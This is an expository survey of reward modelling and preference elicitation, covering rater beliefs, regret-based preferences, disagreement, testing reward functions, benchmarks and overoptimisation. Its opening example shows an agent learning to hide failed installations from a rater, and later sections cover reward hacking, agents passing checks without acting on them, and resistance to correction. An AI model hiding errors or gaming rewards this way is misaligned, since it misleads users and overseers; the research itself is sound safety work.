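Suppose a user asks an agent to install software, and a rater reads the agent's log. A failed installation is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if the agent hides it, because the user then has to find the problem. Not trying is worth 0. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it didn't try. The rater therefore values an empty log at −1.2, which is better than the −5 for a visible error, so the agent learns to hide its errors. It would stop only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

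Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem, overjustification, occurs when the agent wastes effort on making good work visible. Suppose a quiet, successful installation is worth 6, one with a long, tedious log is worth 5, and not trying is worth 0. If a rater who sees no log thinks it equally likely that the agent succeeded or didn't try, they value the quiet success at only 3, so the agent learns to produce the long log. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best isn't the best one, it must have at least one of these faults. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation.

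### Recovering values from mistaken ratings

If we know what raters believe, we can try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this on four small simulated cases in which the standard method always learned the wrong policy. A method given the rater's beliefs learned the right policy in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

Some of the rater's values can remain unknown even then. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to hide any errors. The ratings show only how the rater values a mixture of the two cases, so they also fit a reward function that gives the agent extra reward for hiding error messages.

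Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a more general condition for when the correction works. They think it unrealistic that people form probabilities over whole sequences of events, so they describe beliefs in terms of features. Let $f(x)$ list the true features of an example $x$, let $b(x)$ list the features the rater thinks it has, and let $\theta$ be how much the rater values each feature. Then

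$$\text{true value} = \theta \cdot f(x), \qquad \text{rating} = \theta \cdot b(x).$$

We assume that $f$ and $b$ are known and try to find $\theta$ from the ratings. In a simplified version of one of their examples, two programs both work and both have a security flaw, but the rater notices only the flaw in the first.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| True features (works, has a flaw) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
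| Features the rater believes it has | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Rating | −6 | 2 |

We learn from B alone that a working program is worth 2, but we learn nothing about the value of a flaw. Any value would fit, including a large positive one, which would make the reward model favour insecure code. When we add A, we learn that a flaw is worth −8, so we can work out that the rater would value B at −6 if they understood it, although they rated it 2.

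In general, a change $\theta'$ in the weights is invisible if $\theta' \cdot b(x) = 0$ for every example that the rater sees. The remaining ambiguity consists of the effects $\theta' \cdot f(y)$ that such invisible changes have on the true values of all possible behaviours $y$. It disappears if the true features of every behaviour are a weighted sum of feature lists that the rater believed at some point:

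$$f(y) = \sum_x z_{yx}\, b(x).$$

If we can't rule out any weights in advance, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The rater doesn't have to understand everything to meet it. In the example, noticing one security flaw was enough. But if raters never notice a certain kind of problem, no number of ratings will show how much they would mind it. Outside knowledge can sometimes fill the gap. For example, if we know that children dislike moral lessons exactly as much as they like scary stories, we can infer how much a child likes scary stories from their ratings of moral lessons.

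The main difficulty is knowing $b$. Lang and Forré show that an approximate belief model can be enough if it represents every combination of values and ratings that the true one can, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest using a capable language model's internal features. To imitate the rater's blind spots, one could use an earlier, weaker version of the same model, or prompt the model to think like a typical rater. One would then learn $\theta$ from the imitation's features and apply it to the capable model's.

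They have not tested this, and a weaker AI may well overlook different things from a person. Their main results also assume that raters give numerical scores. Comparisons leave the zero point unknown, which is harmless only under an extra condition that the internal features of language models usually don't meet. For now, improving what raters know, for instance by having the agent's logs record every error, seems more practical and is safer than fitting a belief model that nobody can check.

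### Do raters compare rewards or decisions?

Even raters who see everything may not be comparing what the reward model assumes. The standard assumption is that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one in which the agent's decisions were closer to the best available. When the result of each action is certain, the regret of a clip is

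$$V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward collected} + V^*(\text{end})\big],$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a position if the agent acts perfectly from then on.

Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of -1 for each step and 50 on arrival. It starts ten steps from its destination, so its starting position is worth 40. In clip A it drives three steps towards the destination. In clip B it drives three steps away and picks up a coin worth 1.

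| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected | −3 | −2 |
| Value of the final position | 43 | 37 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |
| Chance of being preferred, by reward collected | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 99% | 1% |

The choice between the two accounts also affects what we can learn from comparisons. If people compare only the reward collected in clips of equal length, adding 2 to the reward for every step would not change any of their answers. But the van would then get a reward of 1 per step instead of -1, so its best policy would be to drive around forever without arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify which policies are best, while those based on reward collected may not.

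To find out which account fits people better, the researchers taught participants a delivery game in which the rewards were amounts of money, then collected 1,812 comparisons from the 50 people who passed checks of understanding. The average loss on comparisons held back for testing was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for reward collected and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave, so neither account predicted individual answers well.

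The choice between the two assumptions mattered more when there were few comparisons. With about 20 to 90 comparisons, assuming regret led to a near-optimal policy more often, but with about 180 or more, both assumptions always did. These results come from one simple game, though, and the regret assumption only holds if raters can recognise a good decision, which is doubtful for a task they couldn't do themselves.

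People's answers also depend on what they are asked to compare. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that showing people the totals relevant to one of the accounts, or training them to use that account, moved their answers closer to it. Rewording the question helped in some cases. For one of the accounts, the training failed when people had to apply it to a new task, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring. Still, it may be easier to ask a question that suits the reward model than to guess how people interpret a vague one.

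The two accounts largely agree for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, but they differ again for agents that take many steps, because a rater may see only part of what an agent does.

### What raters expect the agent to do next

Regret as defined above assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends, but a rater may not believe that. Suppose a cliff road saves a car ten minutes, and falling off would be as bad as losing 500 minutes. A rater who thinks the car has a 1% chance of falling prefers the cliff road, because the expected loss is five minutes. A rater who puts the chance at 4% prefers the longer road, because the expected loss is 20 minutes. The two raters have the same values, but a reward model would learn opposite preferences from their comparisons.

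In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the perfect policy in the formula with the policy the rater expects the agent to follow. They tested how this expectation affects training, using simulated raters and an agent that sometimes moved at random near a cliff. At three of the four levels of randomness, training worked best when the rater's belief about the level was correct. With 10% random moves, however, a rater who wrongly assumed that the agent never moved at random produced a better result than one who knew the true level (3.1 against 1.5 points).

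They also tested whether such beliefs affect people's answers. Before comparing driving clips, some participants watched a video of the car driving well, others watched it crash, and a third group saw no video. Each group had 46 people after exclusions. The analysis used only answers that people were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving, a small but statistically significant effect (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The result is good evidence that expectations can affect ratings, but weak evidence of how much they do in ordinary use. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the agent currently does, including its failures.

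### Raters who disagree

Most reward models give each answer one score, regardless of the rater. Suppose 60% of raters prefer brief answers, with a utility gap of 2, and 40% prefer detailed ones, with a gap of 4. Under the logistic rule, the first group chooses the brief answer 88% of the time and the second group 2% of the time, so raters choose it about 54% of the time overall. The reward model therefore gives the brief answer a lead of only 0.14, as if everyone were nearly indifferent, and an optimiser then gives brief answers to everybody. Yet if both groups' utilities are on the same scale, the detailed answer's average utility is higher by 0.4. The logistic rule loses most of the information about strong preferences because choice rates can't exceed 100%.

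The result can also depend on which other options people compared. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single reward model fitted to people with different preferences ranks options by Borda count, which averages how often each option beats the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If people compared only A and B, A would win 60% of the time and get the higher score. But when C is included, A wins 60% of its comparisons across all the pairs and B wins 70%, so B gets the higher score.

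Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign that people may disagree, and a cautious optimiser can then judge the answer by the low end of its distribution. In their tests, this made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. But a distribution doesn't show which users want which answer. If each pair of answers has only one anonymous rating, an even split across similar pairs could mean either that raters disagree or that every rater is unsure.

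Personalised reward models use each person's own answers. Training a separate network for every user would take far too many comparisons, so a common method learns a small set of reward functions from everyone and a few weights for each person:

$$r_i(x) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, r_k(x).$$

A new user then has to answer only enough questions to estimate their weights. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported in 2025 that about ten answers were enough, and that people preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time. The shared functions still limit what the model can represent, so it may poorly fit a person who cares about something few others do.

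Personalisation also assumes that people disagree because they want different things. Two programmers may both hate security flaws, but only one may notice the flaw in a piece of code. A personalised reward model would treat the other as indifferent to such flaws and keep recommending insecure code to the person less able to spot them. Before fitting separate rewards, an elicitor should tell both programmers about the flaw and ask them to compare the programs again.

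## Testing the estimates

An elicited model and utility function should be tested before an optimiser acts on them. The easiest tests show only whether the estimates match what the person says. Harder tests show whether an optimiser using them would do what the person wants, including in situations the person was never asked about.

### Predicting new answers

The usual first test is to fit the estimates to most of a person's answers and predict the rest. The score is hard to interpret without knowing the highest score possible. Suppose someone has a definite preference between the two options in every question but independently gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If asked the same question twice, they give the same answer when both answers are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. A model with exactly their preferences would predict 90% of their answers,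 so one that predicts 85% has little room to improve.

An elicitor can estimate this ceiling by repeating some questions on another day. If people repeat a share $r$ of their answers, the highest possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2r - 1}}{2}.$$

This assumes that errors are equally common on every question, but people change their answers mostly on close decisions, so the true ceiling is slightly lower. Without repeated questions, a figure like the heart transplant study's 75.8% is hard to judge.

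The ceiling on accuracy is lower when one model has to predict many people. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines two datasets in which several raters judged the same answers. In one, some raters preferred one answer and some preferred the other in 46% of the pairs. In the other, helpfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 differed by at least two points for 43% of the answers.

Small samples are also unreliable. With 20 held-out answers, a model that is right 80% of the time in the long run can easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%.

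Beliefs need two tests, one using new questions to check whether the elicited model matches what the person believes, and one using calibration questions to check whether those beliefs are true.

Testing a model on held-out answers won't reveal faults that those answers share with the ones used to fit it. If a programmer rating code never notices security flaws, a model that ignores those flaws can predict the ratings perfectly. The test also covers only the kinds of options in the data, and a good optimiser will find other kinds.

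### Cycles and dominated choices

Someone with a utility function chooses A over B, B over C and C over A only by mistake. If they get each comparison wrong 10% of the time, their three choices form a cycle 9% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who chooses at random. Six options contain 20 such triples, so we would expect about two cycles from errors and five from random choice. A cycle caused by errors will usually disappear when the person answers again, but one caused by always choosing the patient who is better on more features will recur every time.

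A choice is dominated when another option is better in every respect, such as a flat that is cheaper, larger and closer to work. Someone who picks the worse flat may not be paying attention, or may want something the elicitor left out, such as a quiet street, so it is worth asking them before discarding their answers. Stated probabilities need similar checks. For example, the chance of a storm and a power cut together can't be higher than the chance of a power cut.

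These checks have to use the person's own answers, because a fitted utility function is consistent even when the answers aren't. They can't detect a consistent misunderstanding. Someone who mistakes monthly rents for weekly ones can pass every check and still give the wrong weights.

### Distances between reward functions

Comparing the numbers in two reward functions directly is a misleading way to judge whether they would lead an optimiser to do the same things. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies. A reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its negation, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders.

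Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC in 2020 that ignores two harmless differences: the scale of the rewards and any potential function added to them. It first replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions. Any potential function cancels out of this expression. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two adjusted reward functions, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

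EPIC doesn't use the transition model, so it can count differences that have no effect in a particular environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that do use it. One version replaces each reward with

$$Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which is how much better it is to take action $a$ now, and act at random afterwards, than to act at random from the start. It then divides by the overall size of these numbers and measures how far apart the two sets are.

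In the earlier example, action $a$ earns 0 and $b$ earns 1, while an altered reward function gives 9 for $a$ and then −1 at every later step. The distance calculation assigns −0.5 to $a$ and 0.5 to $b$ under both reward functions, so the distance between them is zero. If the environment changes so that $a$ leads to the other state, the altered function's values become 4 for $a$ and −4 for $b$, and the distance rises to 2, the maximum. The distance is therefore informative only if we calculate it for the environment where the optimiser will act.

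Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits how much an optimiser can lose by using one reward function in place of the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC gives no such guarantee. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC distances had a correlation of 0.78 with actual losses, compared with 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC. Estimating the distance from samples is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, two equivalent reward functions had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, although the estimates still ranked the alternatives correctly.

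Outside simulations, we don't have the true reward function to compare estimates with. We can still measure the distance between estimates from two sessions or two question formats. But if both formats bias people's answers in the same direction, the estimates will be close to each other even though both are wrong.

### A short exam for an agent

Sometimes we want to check an agent that already has its own reward function. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a driving test. The examiner only needs to find out whether the agent would act well by the examiner's standards, without learning its whole reward function.

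Suppose the examiner's reward is a weighted sum of features. For each state $s$, take a best action $a$ and a worse action $b$, and let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the discounted total of each feature that the examiner would expect after $a$. The agent's weights $w'$ pass if

$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

for every such pair. Any policy that is best for the agent is then also best for the examiner. The inequality has to be strict, because an agent with zero reward for everything would satisfy a weaker one and could do anything. Many of the conditions follow from others, so the exam can leave them out.

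In one small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal worth 50, losing 1 for each step on land and 50 for each step in water. Two questions were enough to certify the agent: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it preferred land to water.

This proof requires the agent to act optimally for its own reward function, which must be a weighted sum of the same features. An examiner who can see only which actions the agent takes cannot be certain, because the agent might act differently next time.

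Brown and colleagues also tried exams for a simulated driving task in which the examiner's weights had to be inferred from comparisons. With a simulated examiner, the best exams classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them had only six questions. In a pilot with real people's comparisons, accuracy fell to 72%. The method is promising for narrow tasks, but 72% accuracy is too low to certify a car.

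An agent can also pass the exam while wanting something that isn't on the list of features. If the grid-world agent liked trampling flowers, neither question would reveal it. The exam also wouldn't detect an agent that gives the approved answers but doesn't act on them.

### What past choices imply in new conditions

An agent can behave well in every situation we have observed and still surprise us in a new one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much we can predict from an agent's past behaviour. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and is right about the effects of its actions in the conditions we observed.

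In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. We want to know which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the existing data, 40% of patients had that level anyway.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among the 40% who already had this level | 100% | 50% |
| Recovery among the other 60% if the drug changed their level | unknown | unknown |
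| Possible overall recovery with the drug | 40% to 100% | 20% to 80% |

The AI could believe anything about the 60% without contradicting the data. It could therefore believe that treatment A is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than B to 80 points better, so we can't predict its choice. If more than two thirds of patients had already had this blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, the AI would have to believe that A is better. Observing the agent in more environments can only narrow the range. If we know that something has changed but not how, we can't use past behaviour to rule anything out.

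A fitted model will give a definite prediction for patients on a new drug even when the data don't support one. Estimates of what a person wants and believes have the same problem. A practical check is to hold out a whole condition instead of random answers. For instance, one could fit a courier's preferences to trips on free roads and then predict their choices on toll roads.

The bounds don't show whether we are mistaken about what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose it pursues its own measure of health, which is favourable for at least 90% of patients who recover. The range then widens to between 64 points worse and 82 points better. With no known link between the two measures, the range covers every possibility.

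### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers usually compare reward models on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the correct answer higher than three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%.

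The highest score that Malik and colleagues list is 84.1%. By mid-2026, scores were only slightly higher. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports 85.1%, and *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0%, or 86.0% with extra reference material for each question. Some papers report scores above 90%, but they compare only two answers at a time, so guessing would score 50%.

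How well the benchmark score predicts a good policy depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a language model, and the quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the score. The score was much less predictive when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Reward models scoring from 50% to 69% produced similarly good policies, while some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different family of language models than the policy. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), had found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

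*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* shows how far the two measures can diverge. It trained the same language model with different rewards and measured the average gain on three tests of writing and instruction following.

| Reward | RewardBench 2 | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a leading reward model | 84.1% | 3.9 points |
| Rubric for each prompt | 77.0% | 6.9 points |
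| Rubric and an overall rating | 84.7% | 7.5 points |
| Rubric, overall rating and automatic checks | 85.1% | 9.6 points |

One reason is that some ranking errors matter more than others. If a reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one but scores both below the policy's current average, training will usually make both less likely, so the mistake does little harm. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) stopped counting such mistakes and usually better predicted which reward model would work best. But across 13 reward models and four language models, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model in place of the true preferences.

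A reward model can also reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that explain their verdicts, which scored 87.9% and 88.5% on a two-answer version of RewardBench 2. A policy trained with the first kept improving, while one trained with the second collapsed. When the second model's verdict was correct, its explanation was wrong in 37% of cases, compared with 20% for the first. In one illustration, a model prefers a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. Another AI model judged the explanations, but any project could check a few dozen by hand with little effort.

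A general benchmark also can't show whether a reward model suits a particular group of users, because people outside that group decided which answers were correct. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests individual preferences and reports that its scores correlate more closely with the quality of the resulting policies than other benchmarks' scores do. For most projects, it seems best to use a benchmark to draw up a shortlist, then train a small policy with each candidate and have the intended users compare the results.

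### Checks for a small project

Suppose a relocation firm wants software that recommends flats to a client. It could test its estimates in this order:

1. Ask 60 comparisons over two days, ten of which repeat earlier ones. Include a few pairs in which one flat is better in every respect, and some sets of three flats compared in all three ways.
2. Look at the repeats, dominated choices and cycles before fitting anything. If the client repeats barely more than half their answers, rewrite the questions.
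3. Fit the weights to 40 of the 50 different questions and predict the other ten. Rotate until the model has predicted all 50, and compare its accuracy with the ceiling.
4. Fit each day's answers separately and see which flats the two versions recommend. Different weights matter little if they lead to the same flats.
5. Leave out every question about one kind of flat, such as those outside the city, and try to predict the answers. If the predictions are poor, the software should ask the client before it recommends such a flat.
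6. Ask the client for the beliefs behind their choices, such as how long the commute takes at rush hour, and check them against records. If a belief is wrong, correct it and repeat the questions it affects.
7. Show the client the top recommendation next to a flat they found themselves, without saying which is which. If they prefer their own, ask why, since the reason may be something that none of the questions mentioned.

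## Optimising with an estimated model and utility function

Estimates that pass every test in the previous section can still lead to bad decisions. An optimiser picks the option with the highest score, and an option can score highly because it is good or because the estimates overrate it.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose an optimiser scores 100 options. Their true values follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each score contains an independent error with the same standard deviation. The errors average zero. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the highest of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring option appears to be worth about 3.5. Its true value is on average

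$$3.5 \times \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}} = 3.5 \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 1.8.$$

The choice is still much better than a random one, which would be worth 0. But its true value is half its score, and the best of the 100 options has a true value of about 2.5.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. The gap grows with the number of options. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, if all the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high on average by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and by about 2 with thirty.

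Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each score towards the average before comparing them. In the example, this halves every score, which corrects the forecast but leaves the choice unchanged because the ranking stays the same. The choice can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. A score of 3 with an error of 2 standard deviations shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 2 with an error of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6. An elicitor should therefore record how uncertain each estimate is.

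The same effect can inflate published results. Some researchers have proposed algorithms that assign refugees to the cities where they are most likely to find work. Researchers usually estimate the benefit by using a fitted model's employment predictions both to choose the cities and to evaluate the choice. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated refugees for whom no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method still produced an estimated gain of about 60%, similar to the gains of 22 to 75% estimated in studies of real refugees.

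Accurate predictions on held-out cases don't prevent this, because those cases come from past assignments, not the unusual ones the algorithm picks. Evaluating with a second model fitted to separate data doesn't either, since similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of the 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions relied on a model to evaluate them.

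When past assignments were random, a safer method is to use only the actual results of people whose assignment happened to match the algorithm's choice. This needs far more data, because most people's assignments won't match. The simulation doesn't show that the real gains are zero, and one of the refugee teams has promising early results from a method of this kind.

### Options unlike any in the data

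With independent errors like those above, searching through more options still helps, but less than it appears to. Searching through more options can hurt when the largest errors are for options that are rare or absent in the data.

Suppose relocation software scores every honest listing at its true value, and these values again have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One listing in 1,000 is a scam that scores 10 but is worth −5.

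| Listings searched | Average score of the winner | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

A test on 100 random listings would have a 90% chance of containing no scams, in which case the software would appear perfect.

A utility function can fail in the same way. The client in the earlier swing-weighting example considered flats of 40 to 60 square metres with commutes of 10 to 60 minutes. If we extend their weights beyond those ranges, a 200-square-metre barn three hours from work scores slightly higher than a 60-square-metre flat ten minutes away at the same rent.

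Errors in the model and the utility function also compound. Suppose every option has a 40% chance of a result with utility 2.5, so each has an expected utility of 1. The estimated probability is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, and the estimated utility of the result is equally likely to be 1.25 or 3.75. If only one of the two estimates were wrong, no option's estimated expected utility could exceed 1.5. With both wrong, a quarter of the options have an estimated expected utility of 2.25, and the optimiser picks one of those.

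### Overoptimisation in language models

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. They needed too many ratings to collect from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

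They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by "best-of-$n$", which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far the new policy $\pi$ had moved from the original $\pi_0$, they used the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ over the new policy's answers. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

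where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The researchers chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it held when they went up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons produced better gold scores.

Independent errors could explain why the gold score rose more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve in direct preference optimisation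 and similar methods.

Newer training methods have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to satisfy medical rubrics, with a weaker AI judge providing the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The stronger judge may have its own biases, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the other rose.

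In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points during training, while its answers grew longer and included more citations. A rising overall score can hide a problem. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies that succeeded more often at their task while one kind of failure became more common.

Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make outcomes worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The effect depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation makes more common.

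How far it is worth optimising depends on how much data the proxy learned from. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence. Raising $K$ well above $\log M$ brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The formula fitted experiments with another gold reward model closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The theory assumes that the true values of different answers are independent and follow a normal distribution.

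### When small errors are enough for disaster

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that optimising the world for a slightly altered version of our values could leave almost nothing we care about. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate a proxy for our values has to be to rule this out. They call a proxy catastrophic if the expected true value falls to its lowest possible level as optimisation increases without limit.

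They begin with a finite set of outcomes, scored from 0 to 1, and a test that limits how often a proxy's scores may differ from the true ones. If no outcome is perfect, some catastrophic proxy passes unless the test requires every score to be correct. Their example is a railway junction where two trains collide if both turn.

| Outcome | True value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
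| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy scores three of the four outcomes correctly, but an optimiser using it causes the crash. With ten switches there would be 1,024 outcomes, and one wrong score could still lead the optimiser to cause a crash.

If outcomes vary continuously, a catastrophic proxy exists no matter how strict the test is, because the proxy can match the true values almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at the worst outcome.

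A proxy that values all the right things isn't enough either. Suppose a restaurant's software correctly values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but trades them off at the wrong rate. Depending on that rate, the highest-ranked outcome could be any one where neither can improve without the other getting worse. This includes serving as many meals as possible with zero satisfaction.

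These theorems show only that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say nothing about how likely training is to produce one, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The theorems also assume unlimited optimisation and an optimiser that can reach every outcome. The junction software, for example, can't cause a crash if a mechanical lock stops both trains from turning.

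In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the stronger claim that, under their conditions, virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, and that a safe one would require an impractical amount of information about people's preferences. A robot pursuing an arbitrary goal with superhuman skill could wreck the world, although a robot that moves at random does little harm. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. Their model assumes that the designer fixes the objective without learning anything from the agent's environment, so it doesn't cover people who keep correcting the objective as they see its effects.

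### The case for a limit on optimisation

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit how hard they optimise. They first argue that what a trained system does will always differ from what its developers want. Nobody can write down human preferences completely, and limited data, model size and computing power prevent training from fully achieving even the written objective.

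They then draw on theorems by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and colleagues about strong optimisation. If extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors, optimising the proxy remains useful. If extreme errors are more common, as in the scam example, further optimisation eventually does harm. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for systems with broad goals. Since nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins, they think developers should stop optimising early or restrict the size of the model. They add that a capable agent would probably resist correction, so a mistake might be irreversible.

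The theorems cover only certain families of distributions, and the claim that broad goals fall into the harmful case is a judgement. Critics also dispute that capable agents will tend to resist correction. If we can't tell where the harm begins, we also can't tell where to set the limit. In narrow tasks we can measure the peak, as Yang and colleagues' checks with a stronger judge show. The argument for a fixed limit is strongest where no such check exists or we couldn't undo the damage.

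### Staying near known behaviour

The most common precaution is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(x)] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The penalty keeps the optimiser among options like those the reward model was trained on. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this may depend on their settings. Either way, someone has to decide when to stop optimising, and checking costs money. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the cheap one.

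Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which Cross and colleagues recommend investigating, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of options. With 10,000 listings, choosing from the top 10% gives a 1% chance of a scam and an average value of about 1.7, compared with −5 for the top-scoring listing. The best listing is worth about 3.9, so the quantilizer gives up more than half of the possible gain. All such methods also miss some excellent unfamiliar options, like AlphaGo's famous move.

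Developers can instead collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that the reward model is trained on more of the behaviour it scores. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Their calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and the method requires people to keep rating answers.

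### Penalising uncertainty

An optimiser can also avoid options whose scores are uncertain. One way is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. If four models score one answer 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another 8, 4, 3 and 1, the second has the higher average, but an optimiser that uses the lowest score would choose the first.

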